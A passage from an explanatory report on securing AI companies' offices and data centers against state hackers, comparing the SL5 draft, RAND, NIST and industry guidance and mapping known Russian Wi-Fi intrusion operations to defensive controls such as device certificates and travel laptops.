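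Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may also require a newer version of ICD 705, the government standard for secure rooms, and additions for AI data centers. The draft cites version 1.5 of ODNI's detailed construction specifications, *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, from March 2020.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still a preliminary draft. A web copy hosted outside the project's site gives 43 as the number of controls and June 4, 2026, as the date of its latest update. No finished version seems to have appeared by early December.

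### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a data center that only runs trained models. The design aims for SL5 and divides the system into strictly separated parts. Data passes between them through data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A hacker who got in through a diode could send commands but would receive no reply over the same link. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

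RAND concludes that companies could build such a facility today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues seem less optimistic, since they find that current AI chips lack some of the hardware protections SL5 needs. The difference may come partly from the facilities' purposes. RAND's facility would run fixed software with limited connections, while the SL5 Standard also has to accommodate researchers who train models and keep changing the code. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but it also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim that companies could build the facility now still needs a practical test.

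RAND's summary of the design mentions restricted physical access but not Wi-Fi, emanations or neighbors. One-way links would help against a team that had broken into a guard's or contractor's network nearby, because that network would have no ordinary two-way connection to the models.

### Protecting ideas in an office

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give more guidance on securing offices. Each security level adds measures to those of the level below, and they present these measures as a description of what each level probably requires, not as rules.

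At level 3, a company prevents people from watching through windows, keeps desks clear in sensitive areas, divides its network into segments and bans personal devices from AI research. Level 4 is the first to deal thoroughly with a hacking team outside. At that level, the company has no wireless internet in secure facilities where people work on insights. It shields rooms against radio leakage, monitors for suspicious radio signals, soundproofs rooms and plays noise at the windows to mask speech. Sensors along the perimeter detect intruders.

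Level 4 also limits remote work to approved fixed locations and sets strict rules on international travel by staff. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights, and the company may provide living quarters on site.

Because a locked server room can't protect what researchers know, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely most on dividing the work into compartments, so that a spy who overhears one team learns only part of the method.

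### What the general standards cover

Few companies will follow an SL5 draft, so the general standards may have more influence on ordinary AI data centers. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, by Guo and Tomlinson. It analyzes threats to the computing environment and suggests basic protections. NIST accepted public comments until September 25 and does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

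The draft is of little use against a team hacking from the parking lot. Guo and Tomlinson leave the security of the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. They discuss leaking signals mainly as a way for one customer to spy on another through shared hardware. However, they recommend strict checks on every user and device, regardless of location, which would limit what an intruder could reach from a hacked office network.

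Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centers lack established security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven baseline, such as NIST's catalog, and adding requirements specific to AI. The SL5 Task Force built its draft this way. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final text may become part of government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

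Guidance from the physical security industry starts earlier, with the choice of land. *Data Center Security Principles*, published in 2026 by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, contains twelve short principles. The first is that security staff should take part before the company buys land or signs a lease, and should consider current and future neighbors. Future neighbors matter because an empty lot beside a data center may later hold a hotel or a rented office. The principles don't mention Wi-Fi or emanations, and the association plans to publish more detailed best practices.

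The Security Industry Association recommends using fewer vendors and product types, because a simpler system is easier to maintain. This conflicts with the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which requires every connection between facilities to pass through encryption devices from two different suppliers in sequence, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both approaches can be right for different equipment. Using one brand of door reader may save money and reduce mistakes, but a second supplier is worth the trouble where a single flaw would expose the most valuable data.

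| Source | Status | Wireless networks | Emanations | Distance and people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft, version 0.1 | Banned in Red Zones | Shielded rooms and racks, strength undecided | Fences and controlled areas, no fixed distance |
| RAND's inference design | Research report, August 2026 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Restricted physical access |
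| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Research report, July 2026 | None in secure facilities from level 4 | Shielding and radio monitoring from level 4 | Window protection from level 3, perimeter sensors from level 4 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | NIST draft, comments closed in September 2026 | Not covered | Mainly leaks between customers on shared hardware | Left to a related initiative |
| Security Industry Association | Published principles, detailed practices to follow | Not covered | Not covered | Neighbors considered before buying land |

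### Which controls would have stopped the known operations

The best-documented Russian operations offer a practical test of these defenses.

| Operation | What the attackers needed | Control that removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lausanne, 2016 | A working laptop on hotel Wi-Fi, and a password that opened the home network | The traveler's own mobile connection, and remote logins tied to a device | Malware that uses the owner's open session, or tampering in the hotel room |
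| The Hague, 2018 | A parking space within radio range, and Wi-Fi logins to capture | Device certificates, and cables for sensitive work | Eavesdropping on speech and screens, and the infection method that the Dutch did not explain |
| Nearest neighbor attack, 2022 | Guessed passwords that opened the Wi-Fi, a hacked computer in range, and later a link from the guest network | Device certificates, and tested separation of the guest network | A hacked company laptop that already holds a certificate |
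| CaptiveCrunch, 2026 | Control of the hotel's Wi-Fi device, and guests who trusted its pages | Mobile data instead of hotel Wi-Fi, and a block on sign-in by code | Places without mobile coverage, and employees' personal accounts |

A company could introduce most of these controls without moving offices, and none requires a shielded room. They would have made all four operations much harder. But the hackers had chosen methods that suited these particular targets. If an AI company blocks those methods, a determined intelligence service may try an insider, a microphone or a hacked supplier instead, which is why the higher security levels exist.

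### Wi-Fi and the networks behind it

Of the defenses in the table, device certificates protect the most, because an attacker can no longer join the Wi-Fi with a guessed or captured password. This only works if the company turns off password logins to that network completely. If it keeps them as a backup for old phones or visiting executives, an attacker can use them too.

Printers, meeting-room screens and building sensors often can't use certificates. They need a separate network with very little access, or one of them may become the easiest way in. The company also needs a fast way to revoke the certificate of a lost laptop. It needs a careful process for issuing new certificates too, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen password could request one.

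The guest network should connect only to the internet. The organization in Washington was wrong to think that its guest Wi-Fi was isolated, so a company should have someone join as a guest and try to reach internal systems, and repeat the test after every major change. It should also test the boundary between the office network and the network for weights or the most sensitive research, and an employee's ordinary login should not work on both.

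Wired connections are the best defense for a few people and machines. A company can set up a wired room, with phones left outside, for staff who manage encryption keys or the most valuable research. It should also disable the Wi-Fi adapters in desktop computers that already have a cable. In Washington, the hackers reached their target through an unused adapter of this kind in a neighbor's office. Disabling these adapters therefore also protects the company's neighbors, and the company benefits if they do the same.

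### Finding unknown transmitters

Radio sensors in the ceiling can record every access point they detect and compare it with a list of the company's equipment. An unknown device that broadcasts the company's network name may be an evil twin. Security staff can compare the signal's strength at several sensors to estimate whether the device is in the building, next door or on the street, and then go and look for it.

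Sensors that raise an alarm for every unfamiliar wireless device produce many false alarms in a city. In an office tower, they may pick up hundreds of harmless networks, and employees' phones create more when used as hotspots. Alarms for networks that copy the company's own network name are more useful.

Sensors can't detect a team that only listens, because it transmits nothing. The equipment in The Hague could also manipulate Wi-Fi traffic, which requires transmitting, so sensors might have detected it then. Its 4G link would have looked like any other mobile connection. In the nearest neighbor attack, the transmitter was an ordinary office computer in a building full of them. An employee's username on a device the company did not own would have been a better clue.

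Wireless sensors are good at finding fake access points and forgotten devices but poor at detecting an attacker who only listens. They are worth installing in offices that hold secrets, once the company has secured its Wi-Fi logins.

### Laptops for travel

A travel laptop should hold only what the trip requires. A researcher giving a talk may need only the slides and a mailbox with limited access, without any code or route to training systems. Malware on such a laptop would still be a problem, but the intruder would find much less than on the laptop in Lausanne.

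A mobile connection, through a phone or a built-in modem, avoids the hotel's portal and whoever controls it. A VPN protects traffic on hotel Wi-Fi once it connects, but many portals make guests open a web page first, and the CaptiveCrunch hackers attacked at that point. The company can also block sign-in by code for employees who don't need it, so that a traveler fooled by a fake page can't hand over the account that way.

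After the trip, the company should inspect or wipe the laptop before it rejoins the office network. This would have helped the American government employee who carried an infection home from a European hotel in 2016. Mobile networks are also risky, particularly in countries where the government can order the operator to cooperate, so a company may decide that some people should take no work devices to those countries.

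### Working with counterintelligence

Intelligence services found the GRU team in The Hague. Dutch intelligence also supplied the 2025 tip about the teenagers. A company cannot follow foreign officers from the airport or check who they are, and its guards have no authority over a car parked legally at the hotel next door.

An AI company can prepare to receive warnings and help investigators. Someone at the company should establish contact with the local counterintelligence service before anything happens and give it a phone number that a responsible person answers at night. Guards can note vehicles that return repeatedly, and staff can report strangers who ask unusually precise questions. The company should also keep camera footage and Wi-Fi records long enough to check them against a later warning.

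A relationship with an intelligence service takes very little to maintain, but a company can't count on a warning. As the OPCW's host country, the Netherlands had a special duty to protect it. A private company has a weaker claim on a service's attention, and the service may prefer to watch the spies for a while before it tells anyone.

### What AI companies disclose about their security

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force noted that there is no public information on which level the leading companies have reached. The speaker added that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, though companies were likely to restrict the weights to data centers. If laptops did hold weights, a stolen laptop or a hacked hotel connection could have exposed them directly.

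According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at leading AI companies do not reach SL5. The task force also thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach that level. Its members include security staff from those companies, so they have some inside knowledge, but they also have an interest in showing that the work is urgent.

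In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the protection of its model weights with controls that it said primarily targeted sophisticated non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. These controls correspond roughly to SL3 and could not be relied on to stop a GRU operation. The announcement is now old, and companies have since released much more capable models.

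There are signs of work on stronger protection. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. They note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and contributing does not commit either company to following it. Anthropic has also published a design with Irregular for confidential inference, which uses special hardware to protect the weights and users' data while a model runs. Irregular links the design to RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5. The design is a technical proposal, not evidence of what Anthropic has installed, and it would not prevent someone from overhearing a conversation.

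Companies have a fair reason not to publish a detailed list of their defenses, since it would help an attacker plan. They could still tell regulators which class of attacker they can stop and let an outside team test the claim.

### The objections

The most obvious objection is cost. Fisher puts the price of an area that meets ICD 705 at several times that of a traditional office, so a company with thousands of employees can't reasonably rebuild every floor that way. But only the people and machines that handle the most valuable secrets need such rooms. Everyone else can work in an ordinary office with no network path to those secrets.

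Restrictions on researchers may be an even greater burden than construction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include review of publications and social media posts, reporting of personal relationships, mandatory vacations and screening on the way out of secure areas at level 4. Researchers who are used to open discussion may leave for a competitor with fewer rules, taking what they know with them.

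Experts on both sides generally agreed that strong measures improved security and that their costs were high, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. That depends on the company. Level 4 would be excessive for a small firm that adapts open models, but much easier to justify for a company whose models can do most of its research.

Another objection is that this money would do more good elsewhere. There is no public case of a Russian team working outside an AI company's buildings, while insiders and phishing are proven problems. This is a strong argument against starting with shielding, but a much weaker one against device certificates, separated networks and compartments, which also limit what an insider or a remote hacker can reach.

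Even a company willing to pay may not be able to reach SL5 alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be good enough without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a U.S. national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the country could secure AI systems against the most capable states if that became strategically important. The government would share the cost of preparing, but taxpayers would be supporting some very rich companies, and officials might become involved in decisions the companies prefer to make themselves.

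### What to do now and what to plan years ahead

A company can introduce Wi-Fi certificates, test its guest network, disable unused Wi-Fi adapters and prepare a set of travel laptops within months. Measures such as blocking sign-in by code, turning screens away from windows or moving sensitive meetings to an interior room take an afternoon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider most measures at levels 1 and 2 good practice that many AI companies may already follow. A company can probably reach even level 3 while keeping a recognizable corporate structure, though employees will notice the restrictions.

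Distance from public areas is the hardest protection to add after a data center is built, because the company can't move a nearby public road and may be unable to buy the neighboring land. Shielding, windowless rooms, soundproof walls, entrance vestibules and protected cable routes are also much easier to include in the plans than to add to a working building. Protections inside AI chips take years too, because manufacturers have to design them in.

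Companies that wait may also have to compete for builders. According to Fisher, a January 2025 memo from the US Director of National Intelligence requires all American facilities of this type to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Defense contractors are therefore renovating their secure rooms in the same years that the SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to prepare theirs. Skilled labor and some components are already expensive or slow to arrive.

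A company that isn't sure it will need SL4 or SL5 can keep the option open for much less than the full cost of meeting either level. When it plans a new site, it can buy a wider strip of land, reserve an interior area without windows, and make the floor strong enough to carry shielding later. Before leasing a city office, it can ask who occupies the floors above and below and whether the landlord would allow a shielded room.
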